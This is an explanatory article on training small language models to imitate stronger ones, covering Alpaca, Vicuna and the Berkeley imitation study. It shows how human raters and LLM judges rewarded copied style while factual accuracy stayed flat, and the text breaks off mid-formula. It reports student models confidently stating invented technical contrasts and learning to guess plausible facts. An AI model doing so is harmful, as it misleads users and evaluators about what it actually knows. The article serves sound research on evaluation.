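# How small models that imitate stronger ones mislead evaluations

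## Training a small model on a stronger model's answers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one from nothing takes a vast amount of text and computing power, so developers of smaller models often put questions to a stronger model instead, save its answers and train their own model to reproduce them. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the weaker model trained on its answers is called the student, or imitation model.

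A small model trained on a stronger model's answers soon writes like the stronger model. It is harder to establish how much of the stronger model's ability it gains, because different measures disagree. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported that human raters scored their imitation models close to ChatGPT, but the models improved little or not at all on tests with known answers.

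### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines says that models learn their general abilities at this stage: language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. A model that has only been pre-trained is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks, and it may well follow a question with more questions.

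Supervised fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that corrects this. The developer assembles pairs of prompts and good answers, and the model learns to predict each answer token by token. Fine-tuning lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the given answer, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that token after everything before it. A token that had a low probability adds a lot to the loss, and training shifts the parameters so that it adds less next time. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is true. A false answer in the data shapes the model in just the same way as a correct one.

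The answers used for fine-tuning can come from people or from another model. Fine-tuning a small model, the student, on a stronger model's answers is called imitation. The base model is the student before this fine-tuning.

### One imitation run

Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers released in March 2023, is a simple example of the whole procedure. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) began with 175 human-written instructions, each with an answer. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and prompted it to write more instructions of the same kind and answer them. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in fees.

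The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on those pairs. That took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

Those figures are tiny compared with what went into the base model. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a similar model, reports that pre-training LLaMA 7B took 82,000 processor-hours, compared with 24 for the Alpaca run, and that LLaMA was trained on a trillion tokens. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, estimates that the Alpaca dataset contains about 10 million tokens. The teacher's answers therefore made up roughly one part in 100,000 of the student's total training text.

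Prompts can also come from real users. For Vicuna, researchers mostly from Californian universities collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The conversations already contained the teacher's answers, so the researchers paid OpenAI nothing for them. They filtered out unsuitable conversations, split long ones and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300. They computed the loss only on the chatbot's side, so the student learned to write the answers rather than the users' prompts.

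Both projects attempted broad imitation, which means copying a teacher across every kind of request. Local imitation copies the teacher on one narrow task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or answering factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Gudibande and colleagues, who draw this distinction, point out that broad imitation is harder because the developer needs an extremely diverse set of prompts, and the student must respond as the teacher would to a huge range of requests outside that set. In local imitation, a few thousand examples may cover most of the requests the student will receive.

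### Text in place of probabilities

Training one model on another's outputs is older than chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named it distillation and used more than the teacher's final answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. It is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. These ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not.

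Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Since many of these are too close to zero to influence training, they first flattened them. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for label i, its probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and raising the "temperature" T above its normal value of 1 moves probability towards the unlikely labels. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. With the added task of matching the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, the small network made 74. In a further trial the team removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's general reluctance to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the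 probabilities attached to other digits.

The same method carries over to language models, where the labels are the possible next tokens. The student's loss is then

L = −Σₜ Σₖ q(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with q the teacher's probability for each token k in the vocabulary and p the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Tanzania is", and the teacher gives 90% to "Dodoma" and 8% to "Dar". Classical distillation passes on both numbers. Someone who has only the teacher's written answer sees "Dodoma". In that case q is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, and the formula shrinks to the ordinary fine-tuning loss given earlier. Lambert derives the same result for whole answers: distillation from text is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher happened to write.

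People who imitate a commercial model can usually train only on the answers it gives to their prompts, because the company behind it keeps the next-token probabilities, training data and design private. Even when the probabilities are available, matching them token by token requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, and models from different companies seldom do. People now use "distillation" for both matching probabilities and training on answers. This broad sense, any training that passes a teacher's behaviour to a student, fits most discussion of chatbots.

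Training on the teacher's text without its probabilities may matter less than one would expect. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, the frequencies of its words approach its probabilities, so training on sampled text is a noisier way to approximate training on the probabilities. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on one dataset of 939,000 instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. Averaged over five benchmarks, the student scored 51.5 when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, partly on text the student itself had written, and 50.5 when it was trained only on text sampled from the teacher. Nearly all of that one-point difference came from a single test of following precise instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers gave 51.6.

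The teacher scored 66.4, about 15 points above every version of the student. It had been trained on the same dataset and could add little to it. When the researchers switched to a stronger teacher, again using its probabilities, the student gained about 4 points. In this experiment, at least, the choice of teacher mattered more than the form of the teacher's output used for training.

### Three kinds of evaluation

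Developers who want to know how close a student has come to its teacher have three main instruments.

In a human pairwise comparison, a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote which. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes on a large scale from users who bring their own prompts. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the probability that raters prefer the model's response to its opponent's. A win rate of 50% means that raters prefer the two models equally often.

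Some evaluators drop ties when they calculate a win rate, while others count them as wins by reporting how often a model was "equal or better". Two models that always tied would each score 100% on the second measure, and a student can score above 50% on it while losing more comparisons than it wins.

The second instrument is the LLM judge, a strong language model that replaces the human rater. The evaluator gives it the prompt and the answers and asks for a verdict or a score. Evaluators use LLM judges mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one preference costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

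A ground-truth benchmark scores a model's answers against a key, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. Common examples are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A language model can help with the marking while the key still determines which answers are correct. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025), for instance, used three models to extract the final answer from each response and check whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

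A benchmark can establish that an answer is correct, but only for questions that have a checkable answer, and much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a tactful email, has none. Raters and LLM judges can assess any answer, but they report a preference, which depends on everything in the answer, including its style. Style here means length, layout, tone and wording, which can all change while the content stays the same.

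### The parity claims of 2023

Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers blind, in pairs, with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on prompts about topics such as email, social media and office tasks. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. With 179 comparisons, chance alone could move the win rate about 7 percentage points in either direction. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also published some of Alpaca's failures, including a confident statement that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, and said it seemed to invent facts often, even compared with its teacher.

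Vicuna followed on 30 March 2023 with a more striking claim in its headline, "90%* ChatGPT Quality". LMSYS based this figure on 80 questions in eight categories, written with help from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. They showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to each question and had it score both out of ten. Vicuna received 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score.

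A ratio of total scores is a generous measure. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which means that it preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%. The scores also depended on the company an answer kept:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (the base model) | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 |
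| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's answers to the same 80 questions earned between 638 and 704 points, depending on which answers they were judged alongside. The untuned base model hardly functioned as an assistant, yet it still earned 74% of Vicuna's total. A score of 92% on this scale is therefore considerably further from parity than it sounds.

The developers were open about much of this. An asterisk in the headline led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and they conceded in the announcement that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, two areas where Vicuna was weak. Some of the same researchers soon published a fuller study of the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). But the headline figure became better known than the caveats. Gudibande and colleagues recount that many people in the technology industry came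 to believe that freely available models were rapidly catching up and that the leading companies would soon have no advantage.

### From experiment to standard practice

Training on a stronger model's outputs has since become the normal way to build a small model. Lambert judges that model-written answers have "largely won" against human ones in the instruction data used for fine-tuning. Boizard and colleagues call distillation from strong teachers' reasoning traces (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) "the standard recipe for building capable small language models". Companies also train small models on their own larger ones. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral, describes models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that learned from larger Mistral models during both pre-training and fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026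 (so far)* (2026) lists other families with distilled members, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

Training on a stronger model's answers has changed since Alpaca, which affects how far the lessons of 2023 still apply. The datasets are far larger. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and, by Lambert's estimate, about 10 billion tokens, a thousand times Alpaca's total. A company that owns the teacher model can also train the student on the teacher's token probabilities, and can have the teacher grade each token the student writes, which corrects the student's own mistakes.

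Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is now mostly a starting point for long stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error against a reward. These stages account for a growing share of the final performance. A student model in 2026 may therefore get some of its ability from its teacher's answers and some from later training that didn't involve the teacher.

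The comparison that made Alpaca and Vicuna famous is still in use, though, and it can still go wrong in the same way. People or LLM judges may rate a student nearly as highly as its teacher because it has acquired the teacher's capability, meaning what a model gets right on tasks with checkable results, including tasks unlike its training data. They may also do so because the student's answers look like the teacher's. The ratings alone may not show which explanation is correct.

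## The 2023 experiments that copied ChatGPT

In spring 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn which explanation held for the models that copied ChatGPT. They had just built such a model. In *Koala* (2023), Geng, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations and other public data. Crowd workers judged the resulting chatbot's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in more than half of the comparisons. The team took this as a hint that well-chosen training data might improve small models more than greater size would. But Koala also stated falsehoods with great confidence, and the team suspected that small models learn the confident style of larger ones before they learn to be as accurate.

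A month later, Gudibande and colleagues, largely the same group, tested that suspicion. They trained models of different sizes on varying amounts of ChatGPT's answers and evaluated them with human raters, GPT-4 and standard benchmarks. They then reversed the advice they had given in April.

### The students and their training data

The team fine-tuned three base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, released by OpenAI in 2019) and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Even the largest amount of imitation data was only about 1/6,700 of what LLaMA saw in pre-training.

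For broad imitation, the researchers gathered existing ChatGPT answers into a collection called ShareGPT-Mix. They started with 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English text. Another 27,000 ChatGPT answers came from HC3, a public dataset that pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The last 10,000 examples were exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

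The prompts in this collection differed widely. The team compared each one with its nearest neighbour in the dataset using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and found an average similarity of 8%, compared with 61% for an older instruction dataset of similar size. They also sorted 50 ShareGPT prompts by hand and found that 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions, 16% were about code and 4% asked for a summary.

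For local imitation, the researchers chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from it, including one about the name of the bird in *The Lion King*. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the ten at random and asked for similar pairs with answers of only a few words. This produced 6,000 new pairs, which they called NQ-synthetic.

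### How the team measured them

For the human comparison, 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated answers to 255 prompts. Each worker saw an answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, unlabeled and in random order. They picked the better one or called them equal. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. The team paid about $15 an hour and spent roughly $5,000 in all. They accepted only workers who had a good record on the site and were in English-speaking countries, but did not look for experts in the prompts' subjects.

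The team removed prompts beforehand that resembled the training data too closely. They also removed prompts that were not in English or involved code, because they did not expect crowd workers to review the answers reliably. This second exclusion was sensible, but it left out coding, one of the areas in which they later found the students weak.

The team then asked GPT-4 to rank the two answers to each of the same 255 prompts, following the procedure LMSYS had used for Vicuna.

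The team used MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions as ground truth. Evaluators often put a few solved examples, called "shots", in the prompt before the real question to show the model what form of answer they want. The team reported results with five shots for MMLU, none for HumanEval and three for Natural Questions.

### High ratings, flat accuracy

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first. The base models had often failed to follow instructions at all, while the students stayed on task.

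This 70% includes ties, so ChatGPT's answer won on only about 30% of prompts. With 255 prompts, chance could shift the 70% by about 6 percentage points either way, but even the low end is far above what you would expect from a much weaker model.

GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the crowd workers', though the team report that GPT-4 favored ChatGPT slightly more. "Slightly" may understate the difference, since the scale on their chart of GPT-4's judgments stops at 50%, while the scale for the crowd workers goes up to 80%.

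The benchmarks gave a different picture. On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions alike, the 13-billion student was no more accurate after broad imitation than its base model, and on some tests it was less accurate. More imitation data did not help. The team published exact figures for Natural Questions:

| Model | Base model | After broad imitation (ShareGPT-Mix) | After local imitation (NQ-synthetic) |
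|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Compared with the same models before they copied ChatGPT, broad imitation lowered the larger student's score on factual questions by 5 points and the smaller one's by 7. Training only on 6,000 examples of ChatGPT answering factual questions raised their scores by 7 and 5 points, respectively. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

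These results fit the view that the ratings reflected style, but they don't prove it. The crowd workers judged answers to open-ended requests, while the benchmarks tested trivia, exam questions and programming. A student model could write emails as well as ChatGPT and still answer history questions less accurately. To show directly that the raters had overlooked errors, the team would have needed to fact-check the same answers that the raters had approved. Instead, they measured style and gave an example of a bad answer that looks good.

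### Style, measured against ChatGPT itself

The team measured how closely the students copied ChatGPT's style by giving both the same prompts and comparing the answers. They checked whether the student wrote lists and summary paragraphs where ChatGPT did, how many words the two answers shared, and how strongly their lengths correlated. They also had GPT-4 judge whether each answer had an authoritative tone.

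ChatGPT's output varies from one attempt to the next, so even a perfect copy would not match a given answer on every measure. The team therefore asked ChatGPT a second time and compared its two answers with each other. This gives a rough ceiling for each measure:

| Measure | Base LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
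| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student used lists where ChatGPT did almost as reliably as ChatGPT itself. The lengths of the base model's answers were practically unrelated to the lengths of ChatGPT's, with a correlation slightly below zero. The correlation rose to 0.62, close to the ceiling of 0.67. The student reached the ceiling for tone at the first measurement.

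The style measures gained much more from the first 20 million tokens of data than from the next 130 million, except for the use of lists, which kept rising. The human ratings also levelled off quickly as the team added data, while accuracy on Natural Questions did not improve over the same range. The ratings thus followed the style measures more closely than the accuracy measures, which is probably the study's best evidence that the raters were responding to style.

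Base LLaMA often did not answer the request, so part of the rise comes from the model starting to respond to instructions, which is a real improvement for the user. The rise in authoritative tone is also less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-4 rated 57% of even the base model's outputs as authoritative.

### A wrong answer in the right format

Gudibande and colleagues chose an example from reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The prompt is a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Readers need to know roughly how the two methods work to see what is wrong with the student's answer.

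In both, a policy π gives each possible action a in a situation s some probability. REINFORCE plays through a whole episode and then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ is the total reward that followed step t. The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely, so actions that preceded a high reward become more likely. The trouble is that Gₜ is noisy. If a program plays twenty good moves and then loses the game through one blunder, the low final reward counts against all of them.

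An actor-critic method adds a second component, the critic, which learns an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come from each situation. The policy is now called the actor. A common version replaces Gₜ with the advantage

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the immediate reward and γ is a number at or just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The advantage is positive if the action turned out better than the critic expected. A good move early in a lost game can now get credit, and the updates become less noisy.

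ChatGPT's answer opens with a short overview, gives three numbered points and ends with a summary that begins "Overall". The two important points are that the critic estimates values and that the advantage makes the updates less noisy. The other, that actor-critic methods use function approximation, is weaker because REINFORCE can use it too. The team rated the answer mostly correct.

The student's answer has the same layout. It too begins with an overview, and it introduces its list with nearly the same sentence about the changes that actor-critic algorithms make "over standard REINFORCE". Four bullet points follow, and then a summary that begins "Overall". The bullet points make these claims:

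- Actor-critic methods use a single critic, while REINFORCE uses a separate one for each action. In fact standard REINFORCE has no critic.
- Actor-critic methods use a single actor, while REINFORCE uses one for each action. REINFORCE has one policy, which covers all actions.
- Actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor together, while REINFORCE learns them separately. The policy and the actor are the same thing, as the student's own opening sentence indicates.
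- Actor-critic methods choose actions by an optimistic estimate of value, while REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate. The actor chooses actions from its policy, and REINFORCE, again, has no critic to consult.

Each bullet point is phrased as a technical contrast and uses the subject's vocabulary, but the contrasts are invented. A reader who does not know reinforcement learning could not tell this from the text, except perhaps from the slip about the policy and the actor. The team picked this example to make their point, so it does not indicate how often such answers occur. It does show what an answer can look like when the student has copied the format of an explanation without its content.

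### More data or a larger base model

Gudibande and colleagues then compared two ways of improving a student. When they increased the imitation data for the 13-billion-parameter model to 150 million tokens, the human ratings, GPT-4's ratings and the benchmark scores stayed roughly flat or fell. All three rose when they instead used imitation to train larger base models, going from 1.5 billion parameters to 7 and 13 billion. They concluded that developers of freely available models should work on better base models, since a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it has already learned.

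The comparison covers only three model sizes, and the smallest model, GPT-2, differs from the two LLaMA models in more than size. It is four years older, and a different company trained it on different data. The team acknowledge that they used size as a stand-in for the base model's general quality.

A study from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington separates the two better. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned four base models of nearly equal size, just under 7 billion parameters, on one mixture of human-written and GPT-written answers. The base models differed greatly in how much text their developers had used for pre-training:

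| Base model | Pre-training tokens | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The average covers five benchmarks and one comparison judged by GPT-4. When size and fine-tuning data were nearly the same, the best base model scored twice as high as the worst. This result is stronger evidence for the Berkeley team's conclusion than their own chart is.

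Later work suggests that the distance between student and teacher also matters. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that a student fully matched a teacher made from the same base model by reinforcement learning. But when they fine-tuned the student on a much stronger model's answers to school mathematics problems, it fell well short of that model.

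### How much the Natural Questions scores can bear

The Natural Questions scores are the best-known numbers in the Berkeley study, but it is unclear whether the prompts used to obtain them included examples. Gudibande and colleagues describe the setting as three-shot in their account of the methods and on their charts. They call it zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no examples, in the caption of the table with the exact scores.

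The difference is not trivial. In *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the base models, Meta's researchers measured accuracy on the same benchmark with different numbers of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 28.1% |
| 64 | 26.1% | 31.9% |

Berkeley's base-model scores of 17% and 20% match Meta's zero-shot scores after rounding. The scores after local imitation, 22% and 27%, are almost as high as those Meta got from the base models by putting five examples in the prompt. If Berkeley's base scores are zero-shot, much of the gain from local imitation may have come from the student learning to give a short answer in the expected form, which a few examples in the prompt can achieve without any training.

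The match could also be a coincidence, because such scores vary with the details of the test. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), which compared many language models under uniform conditions, tested the same two base models with one example each and reported 17.6% and 20.8%, clearly below Meta's one-shot figure for the larger model. With a similar set-up, 17% and 20% could be few-shot scores.

The benchmark's scoring method is another reason for doubt. Natural Questions uses exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to one on a list, after minor clean-up such as ignoring capital letters. If the list has "1995", then "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" scores zero. For *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues had people check the answers to 301 of the questions. With no examples in the prompt,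 text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher model, got 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. Adding 64 examples to show it the format nearly tripled its exact-match score, to 33.9%, but raised its score by human judgement only to 75.8%.

A student trained on long, chatty answers could lose points in this way, so the fall from 20% to 15% may partly reflect a change in how the student phrased its answers. The Berkeley team similarly attribute such losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. However, in the prompt they later published, they asked for one or two words at most, which would limit the problem if the student complied.

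Exact-match scoring may also have lowered ChatGPT's 31%, so the scores don't measure the true gap between student and teacher either. The figures support the more modest claim that broad imitation produced no measurable gain in factual accuracy while producing very large gains in ratings.

### Stated limits and the conference version

Gudibande and colleagues list three things that might change their conclusions. ChatGPT's training data is secret and may have contained some of the benchmark questions, which would inflate its scores. They used only supervised fine-tuning, but a developer could also have the teacher judge the student's answers and train the student on that feedback. They also gathered their data in simple ways, and a more selective method might have taught the student more from the same number of examples.

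Leaked benchmark questions would make ChatGPT's lead look too large, but they could not explain why the imitation models failed to improve on their own base models. Given the other two points, better imitation might have worked, and developers have since gone much further on both.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) appeared the following year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. This version left the Natural Questions and style figures unchanged. It includes the prompt for Natural Questions, which contains three examples, but the table caption still reads "zero-shot".

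They also added two tests. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which broad imitation again brought no improvement. The other was the summarising of news articles, with a score called ROUGE-1 that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. For local imitation they had ChatGPT summarise posts from a different source:

| Model | Base model | After broad imitation | After local imitation |
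|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 |

ChatGPT scored 39.9. Broad imitation did help with summarization, and for the smaller student it helped nearly as much as training on summaries alone. The team kept their statement that broad imitation improved no benchmark they measured, even though these scores contradict it. The exception is less damaging than it may seem, because a summary draws its facts from the article, so the student needs little knowledge of its own, and suitable phrasing and length raise a score based on shared words.

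"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" softened its conclusion between versions. The May 2023 version called imitation "a false promise" and said that only an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better base model could close the gap between open and closed models. The 2024 version said that imitation can usefully teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but falls short of its full promise in many ways.

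### A second laboratory's results

Wang and colleagues, who worked on their study at the same time, also fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on conversations from ShareGPT. Their results agree with Berkeley's only in part:

| Benchmark | Base LLaMA 13B | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 |
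| HumanEval (ten attempts per problem) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 |
| TyDiQA (reading in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 |

The student remained far below ChatGPT on every test. Its reading in other languages got much worse, but it improved on the other four tests. Its mathematics score almost doubled, whereas the Berkeley team had seen no gain in mathematics.

Differences in the set-up account for some of this. Wang and colleagues gave no examples for MMLU, so a student that had learned to follow instructions had an advantage over a base model that had not. *LLaMA* reports 46.9% for the same base model with five examples, and measured against that score, the gain on MMLU would be about 2 points instead of 7. The mathematics result is harder to attribute to format, because both teams gave their models worked examples on GSM8K and Meta's own figure for the base model, 17.8%, is also well below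 27%.

The contents of the training data seem to matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca dataset instead of ShareGPT, the mathematics score fell from 14.5 to 9.5. They think this happens when a dataset contains few step-by-step answers. In response to the Berkeley study, they argue that imitation data can improve models significantly if it covers a wide enough range of skills and subjects.

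## Why manner is learned before knowledge

In the Berkeley experiments, the student models picked up most of ChatGPT's style from the first 20 million tokens of its answers, while broad imitation never improved their factual accuracy. The training loss explains much of this. A student lowers its loss by predicting any token better, and most of the tokens in a chatbot's answer are part of its style, such as the opening sentence, the list, the connecting words and the summary.

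### How the loss divides between form and fact

If some of the tokens in an answer carry form and the others carry facts, the average fine-tuning loss per token, L̄, splits into two parts:

L̄ = (share of form tokens × their average loss) + (share of fact tokens × their average loss)

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 are form and 5 are facts that the student does not know. Before training, the form tokens have an average loss of 2.0, or a probability of about 14% each. The fact tokens have a loss of 4.0, or about 2% each.

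| | Loss on 95 form tokens | Loss on 5 fact tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.10 |
| After learning only the form | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.675 |
| After learning only the facts, perfectly | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 |

Learning the form cuts the average by two thirds, while learning every fact perfectly would have cut it by less than a tenth. A developer who watched only the average would think the first run had gone very well, even though the student had not learned a single fact.

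Repetition also helps the student learn manner before knowledge. Thousands of ChatGPT's answers end with a summary that begins "Overall", so thousands of examples push the student's parameters the same way, and what it learns from one answer helps it predict the others. A fact such as the capital of Tanzania may appear in one answer or none, and knowing it does not help the student predict an answer about tax law. Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass through their data, so a fact that appeared in one answer influenced only one parameter update.

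The example oversimplifies the split between form and fact. A base model already assigns high probability to facts it knows, and some "form" tokens reflect a useful skill, such as staying on task. A large share of the tokens in a worked solution to a mathematics problem depend on the content. The argument is therefore strongest for answers that state facts and weakest for step-by-step reasoning.

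Experiments have found the same order of learning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Within one or two passes through the data, the model learned to answer in the required form and got nearly all the familiar questions right. It learned the unfamiliar answers only later. When the team trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the task but almost no new facts, answering 95% of the familiar training questions correctly but only 1% of the unfamiliar ones.

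The team also fine-tuned the same base model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. After four epochs, its win rate according to an LLM judge rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. By the end of training, its accuracy on separate factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Training only the attention layers produced over two thirds of the full gain in win rate, reaching 47.2%, and raised factual accuracy to 86.0%. Most of what the judge rewarded evidently did not require the model to store new facts.

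### How a student learns to guess

Imitation can also make a student worse at recognising gaps in its knowledge. If the teacher's answer states a fact, the loss gives no credit for "I don't know". A student without that fact can still lower its loss by producing a name of the right kind in the teacher's confident tone.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this problem before ChatGPT existed. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator does, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. Suppose the demonstrator knows some piece of information h that the model cannot see. The best the model can do is to average over the possibilities:

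P(y | x) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | x)

Sampling an answer from this distribution is the same as guessing a value of h and then writing what the demonstrator would have written if that value were true.

For instance, suppose a teacher always names a film's director when a user asks. For one obscure film, the student can only narrow the answer to three candidates, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A student that imitates the teacher as well as it can will name each candidate at those rates, with no more hedging than the teacher uses when it names the real director. The probabilities still reflect the student's uncertainty, but a user who reads one answer can't see it.

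Gao pointed out that the same thing happens when the demonstrator is merely better at working things out. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a weaker model that copies this habit will get more sums wrong.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. His example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, was a question about the title of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model learned the title in pre-training, fine-tuning on the answer "Solo" teaches it to state facts it has learned. If it didn't, the same example teaches it to answer even when it hasn't learned the fact. Neither the people who write training answers nor a teacher model can determine which case applies. Schulman predicted that small models trained like Alpaca would learn to make things up more often.

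Goldberg (2023) explained in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that answer, which does little harm or good. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and the general lesson of such an example is to invent something plausible. Conversely, a student may copy the teacher's refusal to answer a question that the student could have answered. Both Schulman and Goldberg recommended reinforcement learning, which can penalise false answers.

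Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One noted that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had reported fewer invented statements after supervised fine-tuning than before. Others argued that if training adjusts all the model's parameters, the model may just learn that the film is called *Solo*.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model does learn such answers. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

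The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. It did memorise them all within 50 epochs, but its accuracy on new test questions suffered. The team summarised the relationship as

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

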